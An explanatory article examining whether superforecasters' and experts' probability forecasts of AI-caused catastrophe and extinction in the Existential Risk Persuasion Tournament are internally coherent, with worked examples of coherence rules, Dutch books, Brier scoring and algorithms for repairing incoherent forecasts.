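# Incoherent forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

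## The tournament and the meaning of incoherence

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 were experts. The participants gave probabilities that AI and other causes would kill a large share of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

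Most of these forecasts can't be compared with outcomes for decades, but researchers can detect some errors now. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. Any catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Answers that contradict each other like this are incoherent, and a coherence check is a search for such contradictions among one person's answers to related questions.

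### Who took part and what they did

Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, described the tournament's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of many people's views on existential risks and found none. The best-known numbers were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in his book *The Precipice*. The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where they had done well on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The experts published on or worked on AI, nuclear risk, biological risk and similar subjects.

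Some of the institute's posts swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, according to the same post.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

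The tournament had four stages. First, each participant forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. Then the institute put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, whose members argued and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument and revision. Finally, the teams read other teams' forecasts and discussions, and everyone could update one last time. Even in teams, each person made their own forecasts, which a coherence check requires.

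Participants also had to explain their reasoning in writing, and Karger puts the total at more than five million words. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions and says respondents typically spent dozens of hours on them. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI progress and the state of democracy, and could answer more if they liked.

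### Why outcomes cannot settle the long-run questions

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If it rains, someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

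Forecasts can't be scored for accuracy until the outcome is known. Most of the participants will be dead before questions about 2100 can be scored, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

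Tiny probabilities make it harder still to compare forecasters by their scores, even for the nearest deadline. The typical superforecaster put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. The typical AI expert put it at 0.02%, 200 times as high. If 2030 passes without an extinction, both get a Brier score that rounds to zero at seven decimal places. For their 2100 answers, 0.38% and 3%, the scores would be about 0.00001 and 0.0009. The penalty for one badly wrong weather forecast is hundreds of times larger than that difference. A century without extinction would therefore barely separate the two views, though an extinction would separate them at once.

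The institute paid prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later years it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about each of the long-term risks, so it does little to show which long-run forecasts to trust. The next batch of outcomes arrives only in 2030.

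### The AI questions and the median answers

Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. Participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100.

The institute's short wording of the AI catastrophe question is ">10% of humans die within 5 years". Clancy prints the full wording of a parallel question about engineered pathogens, which has a 1% threshold. To count, a pathogen must kill, within five years, more than 1% of the people who were living when those five years began.

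These are the median answers, as Hadshar gives them:

| Question | Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

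"Domain experts" here means only the AI experts, so the lower row of each pair is based on 29 or 30 people, not all 80 experts. The ratio between the two groups' medians (their middle answers) is much larger for the near dates than for the far one. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', while for 2100 it is less than six times as high.

At one point in the interview with Rodriguez, Karger mistakenly gives the median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 as 6% and 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes.

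### Coherence and its four rules

A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Such a distribution is like a list of every way the rest of the century could go, with 100% of a person's belief divided among the entries. The probability of an event is the total share of the entries in which it happens. If no division gives every probability the person stated, those probabilities cannot all be right. Four rules follow from this definition.

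The first is about nested events, where one event cannot happen without the other. If A cannot happen without B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

If every outcome that includes A also includes B, then B is at least as likely as A. For example, you can't be more likely to break your left leg than to break a leg.

AI extinction by a given year implies an AI catastrophe by that year, although extinction is defined by the population falling below 5,000 and catastrophe by the death of more than 10% of people within five years. World population was about 8 billion in 2022. If no five-year period before 2100 killed more than 10% of the people alive at its start, roughly 1.5 billion people would be left at the end, even with no births. A fall below 5,000 must therefore include at least one period with enough deaths to count as a catastrophe. AI could not cause extinction by 2100 just by stopping births, because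 the babies of 2022 would be 78 by then and far more than 5,000 of them would still be alive. So a person who gives AI extinction a higher probability than AI catastrophe for the same year has made an error.

The second rule covers deadlines. For any event E,

P(E by 2050) ≤ P(E by 2100).

If there is a 20% chance that your boiler breaks by Christmas, the chance that it breaks by the following Easter is at least 20%. This is the nesting rule applied to dates, since the 2100 answer includes everything that could happen before 2050. The difference between the two answers is the probability that the event first happens in between, so a person who says 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 is giving a 7% chance that it first happens in the second half of the century. Clancy uses this kind of reasoning to turn the tournament's pathogen medians into a yearly risk for each period, in a model of whether faster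 science is worth its dangers. If the 2100 number were below the 2050 one, the yearly risk after 2050 would be negative, which is meaningless.

Totals and their parts give the third rule. If T is the event that at least one of A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ happens, then

max(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ)) ≤ P(T) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ).

Suppose bad weather delays your train on 10% of days, staff shortages delay it on 5%, and nothing else ever does. The chance of a delay is then between 10%, if every day of staff shortages is also a day of bad weather, and 15%, if the two never coincide. Checking a forecast against the lower limit requires only one part and the total. Checking it against the upper limit requires a complete list of parts, because a forecaster who worries about a danger that no question covered can give a total above the sum of the listed risks without making a mistake. Forecasters in the XPT could break this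 rule because, as Hadshar notes, the institute asked for total risk in a separate question instead of calculating it from the individual risks.

The fourth rule connects a plain probability with conditional ones. Writing P(E|A) for the probability of E if A happens,

P(E) = P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|not A)P(not A).

If the chance of rain is 50%, and you have a 40% chance of being late when it rains and a 10% chance when it stays dry, your overall chance of being late is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. The overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them.

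Forecasters seldom state all four of the numbers on the right-hand side, but two of them, P(E|A) and P(A), are often enough for a partial check against P(E). The last term can't be negative, so P(E) is at least P(E|A)P(A), and dividing by P(E|A) gives P(A) ≤ P(E)/P(E|A). Someone who puts the chance of being late at 10%, and at 40% if it rains, can't coherently believe that rain is more than 25% likely. The XPT itself had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the institute asked some in a later survey, where participants had to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI had arrived by 2070. The check works only if E is the same event in P(E) and P(E|A), and a small change of wording between questionnaires can invalidate it.

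### Disagreement breaks no rule

All four rules constrain only how one person's forecasts relate to each other. A superforecaster who puts the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% cannot both have the best estimate, but both can be coherent. Someone who answers 0% to every question can also be coherent, so coherence alone doesn't make a forecast good.

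Participants in the XPT argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, remark that this "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents", meaning people who revise their beliefs on new evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. They suspect instead that participants searched for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. That may well be a fault in how people respond to evidence over time, but it differs from incoherence, because a person can ignore every argument for four months and still give a coherent set of answers.

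When forecasters disagree, their medians can fail a coherence check even if each forecaster is coherent. For example, three friends are planning a picnic. One thinks there is a 30% chance that rain will ruin it, another gives 30% to wasps, and the third gives 30% to a late train. Each gives the other two causes 0% and puts the total chance of a ruined picnic at 30%, so each is coherent. But the median for each cause is 0% while the median for the total is 30%, which breaks the third rule.

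Medians can also be coherent when an individual's forecasts are not. If one of the 88 superforecasters had accidentally swapped their answers for 2050 and 2100, the medians would hardly have changed, and that row of the table would still look orderly.

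## Checking the tournament's AI forecasts

### Extinction and catastrophe

The median AI forecasts satisfy the nesting rule. In both groups and for all three dates, the median probability of AI extinction is below that of AI catastrophe.

Together, the two medians also imply a third number. If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe).

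For 2100 this gives 0.38/2.13, or about 18%, for the superforecasters and 3/12, or 25%, for the AI experts. Nobody in the tournament stated these percentages. They are what a person would have to believe to hold both of a group's median answers. The same division for each date gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
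| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', but their implied chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction is only 1.4 times as high. So most of the two groups' disagreement about extinction is about whether AI will kill people on a huge scale at all.

Several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be far harder than killing a tenth of humanity. One team, which Hadshar quotes, pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the outside world. Other forecasters answered that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. It would have more time to do that by 2100 than by 2030, which may be why the superforecasters' implied chance rises so steeply.

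The nesting rule applies only if every AI extinction is also an AI catastrophe, and the definitions allow one tiny exception. Suppose a nuclear war had already reduced humanity to 5,400 people, and AI then killed 500 of them. AI would have pushed the population below 5,000 but killed less than 10% of it. To justify rating AI extinction as more likely than AI catastrophe, a participant would have to think scenarios like this are more likely than all the ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than 5,000 survivors. Nobody could sensibly believe that, so the check is safe to use.

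### Deadlines

The AI risk medians also satisfy the deadline rule, since they rise from 2030 to 2050 and again to 2100 in both groups. Dividing each increase by the number of years gives a rough yearly risk. For the superforecasters, the yearly risk of a first AI catastrophe falls slightly after 2050, from 0.036 to 0.028 percentage points, while the yearly risk of AI extinction becomes almost five times as high. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that later catastrophes would be much deadlier than earlier ones.

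A pair of questions about economic growth fails the same check. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a closing survey, with no prizes for accuracy and no team discussion. One question asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world economic output exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Another asked whether output would ever grow that much by 2100. These were the medians:

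| Group | People answering | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.75% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

In every row, the later deadline has the lower probability. Hadshar acknowledges in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent".

When the median is lower for 2100 than for 2070, at least one person must have made the mistake of giving a lower answer for 2100. If everyone's 2100 answer were at least as high as their 2070 answer, replacing each 2070 answer with the same person's 2100 answer would lower none of the numbers, so the median couldn't fall. This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is very likely, since the number of answers is identical in each row.

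At least 12 of the 23 AI experts said 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 said 5% or less for 2100. Since 12 + 12 is more than 23, at least one expert did both.

The error may have come from the label "transformative AI", which may have led people to picture advanced AI in general and pay little attention to the definition, whereas the 2100 question was simply about growth. In the tournament itself, the five AI experts who answered the 2100 question had a median of 25%, which would fit with 15% by 2070. But five people are too few to show that prizes and discussion would have prevented the error.

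Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, points to a similar failure in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% for this happening because humans couldn't control AI, even though the second event is a special case of the first. Dickens doesn't say whether the same people answered both questions. If they didn't, the results show that wording affects answers, but they don't prove that any individual was incoherent.

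### The total and its parts

The rule about totals is harder to apply, because the tournament's list of dangers was incomplete. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Hadshar gives them, with sums and implied chances of extinction worked out from them:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
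| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Each stated total is higher than the median for its largest single cause, as it must be. The catastrophe medians add up to about 8%, close to the stated 9.05%, but the extinction medians add up to less than half of the stated 1%.

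For 2050 the mismatch is larger. The extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.041%, while the stated total is 0.3%. There are no pathogen figures for 2050, but even adding the full pathogen risk up to 2100 would raise the sum to just 0.053%.

The pathogen figures come from the closing survey. The institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens in the tournament could spread dangerous information, so participants forecast these risks once, without debate. The lack of debate hardly matters for extinction, where pathogens add about 0.01 percentage points to the sum, but it matters more for catastrophe, where they account for 1.8 of the 8 points.

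Causes missing from the list could account for the gap. The institute left out climate change because experts thought its effects would be too slow to kill 10% of humanity within five years. The list also omits nanotechnology and dangers that nobody has imagined. Dickens estimates a 3% chance that unknown risks will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is higher than his estimate for pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war and climate change combined.

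But these missing causes would have to be strangely lethal. Unless the listed catastrophes overlap heavily, the missing causes would have about a 1.07% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.53% chance of causing extinction. Half of their catastrophes would then kill nearly everyone, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear ones, and climate catastrophes are unlikely to be that lethal.

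Nothing may be missing, and the medians may just not add up. In the picnic example, coherent people produced a median total that was too high for its parts. The median total can also be too low. Suppose three people consider two causes that can't both occur. The first gives them 1% and 0%, and the second gives them 0% and 1%, so each has a total of 1%. The third gives them 1% and 1%, for a total of 2%. Everyone has added correctly, but the medians are 1% for each cause and 1% for the total.

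Averages don't have this defect, because if each person's total equals the sum of its parts, the average total equals the sum of the average parts. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, pooled the extinction forecasts of superforecasters and experts, left out answers of exactly zero, and converted the rest into yearly risks. The median total was 0.0287% a year, twice the sum of the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes. The average total was 0.165% a year, only 11% above the sum of the averages.

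That 11% still comes to more than one percentage point by 2100, about as much as the gap between the median total and its parts. So some participants may have included risk from causes that had no question of their own. The averages don't show how many did, because a few very high forecasts strongly affect them. The highest yearly total, for example, implies a 96% chance of extinction by 2100. Yearly rates also don't add exactly when risks are this high.

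### Forecasts that assume human-level AI

The closing survey also had conditional questions, in which participants had to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would.

Hadshar compares these answers with the tournament forecasts of the people who completed the survey, so the medians for AI extinction are lower than those for the full groups. Dividing the plain probability by the conditional one gives the highest probability of AGI by 2070 that fits with both. The last column has the medians when the survey asked about AGI directly:

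| Group | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | Highest coherent chance of AGI by 2070 | Stated chance of AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 22.5% | 13% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 33% | 20% |

Both groups' median forecasts pass this check. For someone with the superforecasters' medians, AGI by 2070 contributes 0.13 × 1% = 0.13% to the total extinction risk of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095% must come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, so the risk in those cases is about 0.11%. For someone with the AI experts' medians, the risk without AGI by 2070 is 1%. Such a risk is possible because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100, and simpler AI could help to start a nuclear war.

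The result depends heavily on what counts as AGI. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The median among the five AI experts who answered was 46% by 2050, above their ceiling of 33% for 2070. The superforecasters' median was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, so a rise of just over two points between 2050 and 2070 would put it above their ceiling of 22.5%. The superforecasters also expected "advanced AI" by 2060, but that question required only a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and a few other tests. These forecasts are not contradictory, because Bostrom might well recognise AGI decades before AI can cheaply replace all human labour.

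The institute also put the superforecasters' forecasts about computing costs and spending into a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Hadshar, the model gave a chance of about 35% that enough computing power for transformative AI would be available by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by that year at 3.75%. These numbers can also be consistent, because the model relies on Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is needed, which the superforecasters may not have shared.

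Another pair of answers in the survey is harder to defend. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072), but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among all experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. So at least roughly 12% of superforecasters and 25% of experts agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072 but gave it less than a 50% chance by 2070. Some may have expected AGI to arise between those dates, or may have used "agree" loosely, so these answers suggest muddled thinking but don't prove incoherence.

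The wording of the conditional question is a more serious problem. The tournament asked specifically about AI, but the survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause or defining the term. Hadshar treats the survey answers as forecasts of extinction caused by AI and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates when they assume AGI.

If participants took the question literally, their answers should be compared with the tournament's forecasts of extinction from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts on that question, the same as the two conditional medians in the table. On this reading, the median forecasts are no higher when AGI is assumed, and the ceiling on the probability of AGI is 100%, so the check can't show that any forecasts are incoherent. The comparison isn't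 exact, because the 6% all-cause median is for experts in every field. Most participants were probably thinking of extinction caused by AI, since the question asked them to imagine a world with AGI, but the ceilings of 22.5% and 33% hold only if they were.

Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, while the survey was open. Someone who became more worried about AI between their last forecast and the survey could also give conflicting answers without holding contradictory beliefs at any one time.

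Expectations have moved further since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expects AGI by 2050, though it covers a different panel and uses its own definition of AGI. An expert who now gives AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, and still puts extinction by AI at 6% if AGI arrives, would have to raise the old 2% estimate for AI extinction to at least 3% to be coherent.

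### Individual answers

The AI risk medians pass the nesting check, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how many individual forecasters would. Suppose 43 of the 88 superforecasters had put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0% and AI extinction at 0.1%, another 43 had put them at 5% and 10%, and the other two had put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. The medians would be exactly the published ones, even though 86 of the 88 had rated extinction as more likely than catastrophe. Nothing suggests that this happened.

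Molly Hickman of the Forecasting Research Institute said in the comments on the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2030 was 21.9% in the first stage. The superforecasters' median was one in a million. To be coherent, the forecaster who gave 21.9% also had to give at least that probability to AI catastrophe by 2030 and to AI extinction by 2050 and by 2100.

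At the other extreme, Grilo found that 7 of 163 participants gave a probability of exactly zero to human extinction from AI by 2100, and 5 of 157 gave zero to extinction from any cause. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and all five for any cause. Grilo considers these answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes the forecasters meant an extremely small number.

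To be coherent, anyone who gives zero to the total must also give zero to every cause. The counts are consistent with this, because more people gave zero to AI (7), nuclear weapons (10) and other natural causes (9) than to the total (5). But the counts don't show whether the five people who gave zero to the total also gave zero to each cause.

Neither Hadshar nor Grilo counts the participants who gave AI extinction a higher probability than AI catastrophe. Anyone could count them using the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public collection of the tournament's code and data that lists forecasts by anonymous user ID. A fair count would use each person's final forecasts, since someone might revise one forecast days before the other. The data include the order of submissions, so the final forecasts can be identified.

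In its notes on the data, the institute says that errors in recording submission times led it to exclude a handful of valid forecasts, but it doesn't mention excluding any for incoherence. When the growth medians contradicted each other, the institute published them and pointed out the inconsistency. The published medians for AI extinction and catastrophe therefore probably include any contradictory answers.

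## How incoherence is measured and repaired

Researchers have developed measures of how incoherent a set of forecasts is, because a simple count of contradictions would treat them all alike, whether someone rated AI extinction slightly more likely than AI catastrophe or a hundred times more likely. They have also developed ways to repair incoherent forecasts. An invented forecaster, Ruth, can illustrate both. She gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance and AI extinction by 2100 a 3% chance.

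### A guaranteed loss

A classic argument against incoherence treats probabilities as prices. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes extinction by 2100. Ruth gives this a 3% chance, so she should be willing to buy the ticket for 3 cents. Another ticket pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. She gives this a 1% chance, so she should be willing to sell that ticket for 1 cent. After both trades she is down 2 cents, and no outcome wins the money back:

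| Outcome | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Total, including the 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | 0 | −$0.02 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0 | −$1 | −$1.02 |
| Extinction | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.02 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, each bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, but together the bets guarantee a loss. Nobody can construct such a set against a coherent forecaster.

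*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes two assumptions behind these arguments. One is that someone who gives an event a 3% chance should pay 3% of the prize for a bet on it. The other is that the fair price for two bets together is the sum of their fair prices. Both are debatable, since a cautious person may turn down a fair bet, and someone who sees how two bets interact may accept either one alone but refuse both together.

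With extinction, the first assumption fails. The winner would almost certainly be dead, so Ruth could sensibly refuse to pay anything for the ticket, however likely she thought extinction was. But the tickets still show what is wrong with her forecasts, because the extinction ticket pays only if the catastrophe ticket does too, so it can't be worth more.

### A better score in every outcome

Another argument for coherence does not involve bets. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. No other forecast can match or beat a coherent one in every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work using the Brier score, and the 2007 theorem covers a much broader class of scoring rules.

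The theorem has three conditions. The total penalty must be the sum of the scores for the separate events. The scoring rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a forecast can't make the score jump. It must also be proper, meaning that people get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. For example, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. The unsquared difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.47 for saying 65%.

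If a scoring rule makes honesty only one of several best strategies, then for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast never scores worse, but it may not score better. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to scoring rules with jumps.

For Ruth, one coherent rival that always wins is 2% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction. If there is no catastrophe, her total Brier score is 0.01² + 0.03² = 0.0010, while the rival's is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. These are the totals for every outcome, and lower is better:

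| Outcome | Ruth: 1% and 3% | Rival: 2% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0.9810 | 0.9608 |
| Extinction | 1.9210 | 1.9208 |

We can see why this works by plotting forecasts on a square, with the probability of catastrophe along the bottom and the probability of extinction up the side. Three of the corners are possible outcomes, namely no catastrophe (0, 0), catastrophe alone (1, 0) and both (1, 1). The fourth corner, extinction without catastrophe, is impossible. Coherent forecasts fill the triangle between the three possible corners, and Ruth's forecast is just outside it. Her Brier score is the squared distance from her forecast to the corner that turns out to be true. Moving her forecast to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners, so her score improves whichever outcome occurs.

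Many other coherent forecasts would not be safe improvements. If Ruth said 50% for both events, her penalty with no catastrophe would be 0.5, or 500 times what it is now. Even lowering her extinction forecast to 1% would worsen her score if extinction happened, and raising her catastrophe forecast to 3% would worsen it if nothing happened.

### Repairing many forecasts at once

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define incoherence as the distance between a person's forecasts and the nearest coherent set. If q₁, q₂, … are the forecasts and p₁, p₂, … are coherent replacements, the squared distance is

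(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …

and the incoherence is the smallest value that any coherent replacements can give. It is zero only for coherent forecasts. Ruth has to move each of her answers by one percentage point, so her incoherence is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. This is also the least that the repair can improve her Brier score, as the first and last rows of the table show.

It is easy to find the nearest coherent forecasts when there are only two, but it can be very hard when there are many. A direct calculation has to consider every combination of events that could occur, and 30 separate events have more than a billion combinations. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by breaking the problem into small overlapping groups, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Their algorithm moves the forecasts in one group to the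 nearest coherent values, then does the same for the next group. Correcting one group can make another group that shares a forecast with it incoherent, so the algorithm cycles through the groups until the forecasts settle.

Suppose Ruth had also given catastrophe from any cause a 0.5% chance. The algorithm would first move AI extinction and AI catastrophe to 2% each. AI catastrophe would then be higher than catastrophe from any cause, so the algorithm would move both to 1.25%. AI extinction, still at 2%, would again be higher than AI catastrophe, so the algorithm would move those two to 1.625%. After more rounds, all three would settle at 1.5%.

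No step can worsen the total Brier score, whatever the outcomes. But the final set of forecasts may still be incoherent, because every small group of forecasts can be coherent even when the whole set isn't. For example, someone might give each of three runners a 50% chance of winning a race and give every possible tie a 0% chance. The forecasts for any two runners and their tie are coherent, but the three chances of winning add up to 150%.

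Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested the algorithm on forecasts from 160 people, mostly students and basketball fans. Each person estimated the probability of 34 events, including combinations such as "this happens and that doesn't". The table shows average accuracy before and after the algorithm repaired each person's answers. The "gap" is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't, so a larger gap is better.

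| Subject | People | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| The economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.140 | 0.186 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.210 |

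The theorem guarantees that repair improves Brier scores, so only the size of the improvement, between 9% and 19%, is informative. The wider gaps are better evidence that repair helps, because the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Even after repair, the forecasts about share prices and Houston had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

The algorithm took about ten seconds to combine all 1,598 share-price forecasts into one set, a job that had taken an earlier method several hours.

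### Errors among tiny probabilities

Squared distance works badly for forecasts like those in the XPT, many of which are far below 1%. If Ruth had said 40% for catastrophe and 42% for extinction, her squared distance would still be 0.0002, even though her extinction forecast would be only 5% higher than her catastrophe forecast instead of three times as high. For smaller probabilities, the squared distance is close to zero even when the relative error is large.

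A common alternative is a logarithmic distance. For each forecast q and its replacement p, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the total is the sum over all the forecasts. This is how much more surprised, on average, someone who believed q would be than someone who believed p, if p were right. A simpler option for nested events is the ratio of the two forecasts. The three measures rank the same errors very differently:

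| Catastrophe | Extinction | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0002 | 0.0055 | 3 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.000000005 | 0.00008 | 100 |

Ruth's error is much worse than the one in the first row when measured by logarithmic distance, but the hundredfold error in the last row is still the smallest of the three. When two small forecasts both shrink by a factor of ten, their squared distance shrinks about a hundredfold and their logarithmic distance about tenfold, while their ratio stays the same. Only the ratio would therefore show how large a contradiction is between the smallest forecasts in the XPT.

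Cut-offs for an acceptable error cause the same difficulty. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit a trader could make against the forecasts under a logarithmic pricing rule, and counts 0.01 or more as a failure. Ruth's forecasts would guarantee a profit of about 0.0055, so she would pass.

The choice of measure also changes the repair. With the logarithmic distance, Ruth's two forecasts move to about 1.7% each instead of 2%. The repaired odds are the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of her original odds, 1 to 99 and 3 to 97.

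This method handles forecasts of exactly zero badly. If Ruth had given catastrophe 0% and extinction 3%, raising the zero even slightly would make the logarithmic distance infinite. The only possible repair would be to lower extinction to zero as well, even if she had entered the first zero carelessly. Hess and Levine also study a version with p and q swapped, which avoids this problem and would move both answers to 1.5%.

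Ratios are also a poor measure when a forecast is zero. Seven XPT participants put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. If one of them had put it at 0.1% by 2050, the ratio between the two answers would be infinite. Replacing the zero with one in a million would make the ratio 1,000, and using one in a billion would make it 1,000,000, so the measured error would depend on an arbitrary choice. Leaving out zeros, as Grilo did when averaging the tournament's forecasts, would hide the contradiction.

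### Which number should move

A repaired forecast can be coherent but implausible. If a repair sets Ruth's forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction both to 2%, they imply that any AI catastrophe is certain to end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply an 18% chance of that. The logarithmic repair has the same flaw because it also makes her two answers equal.

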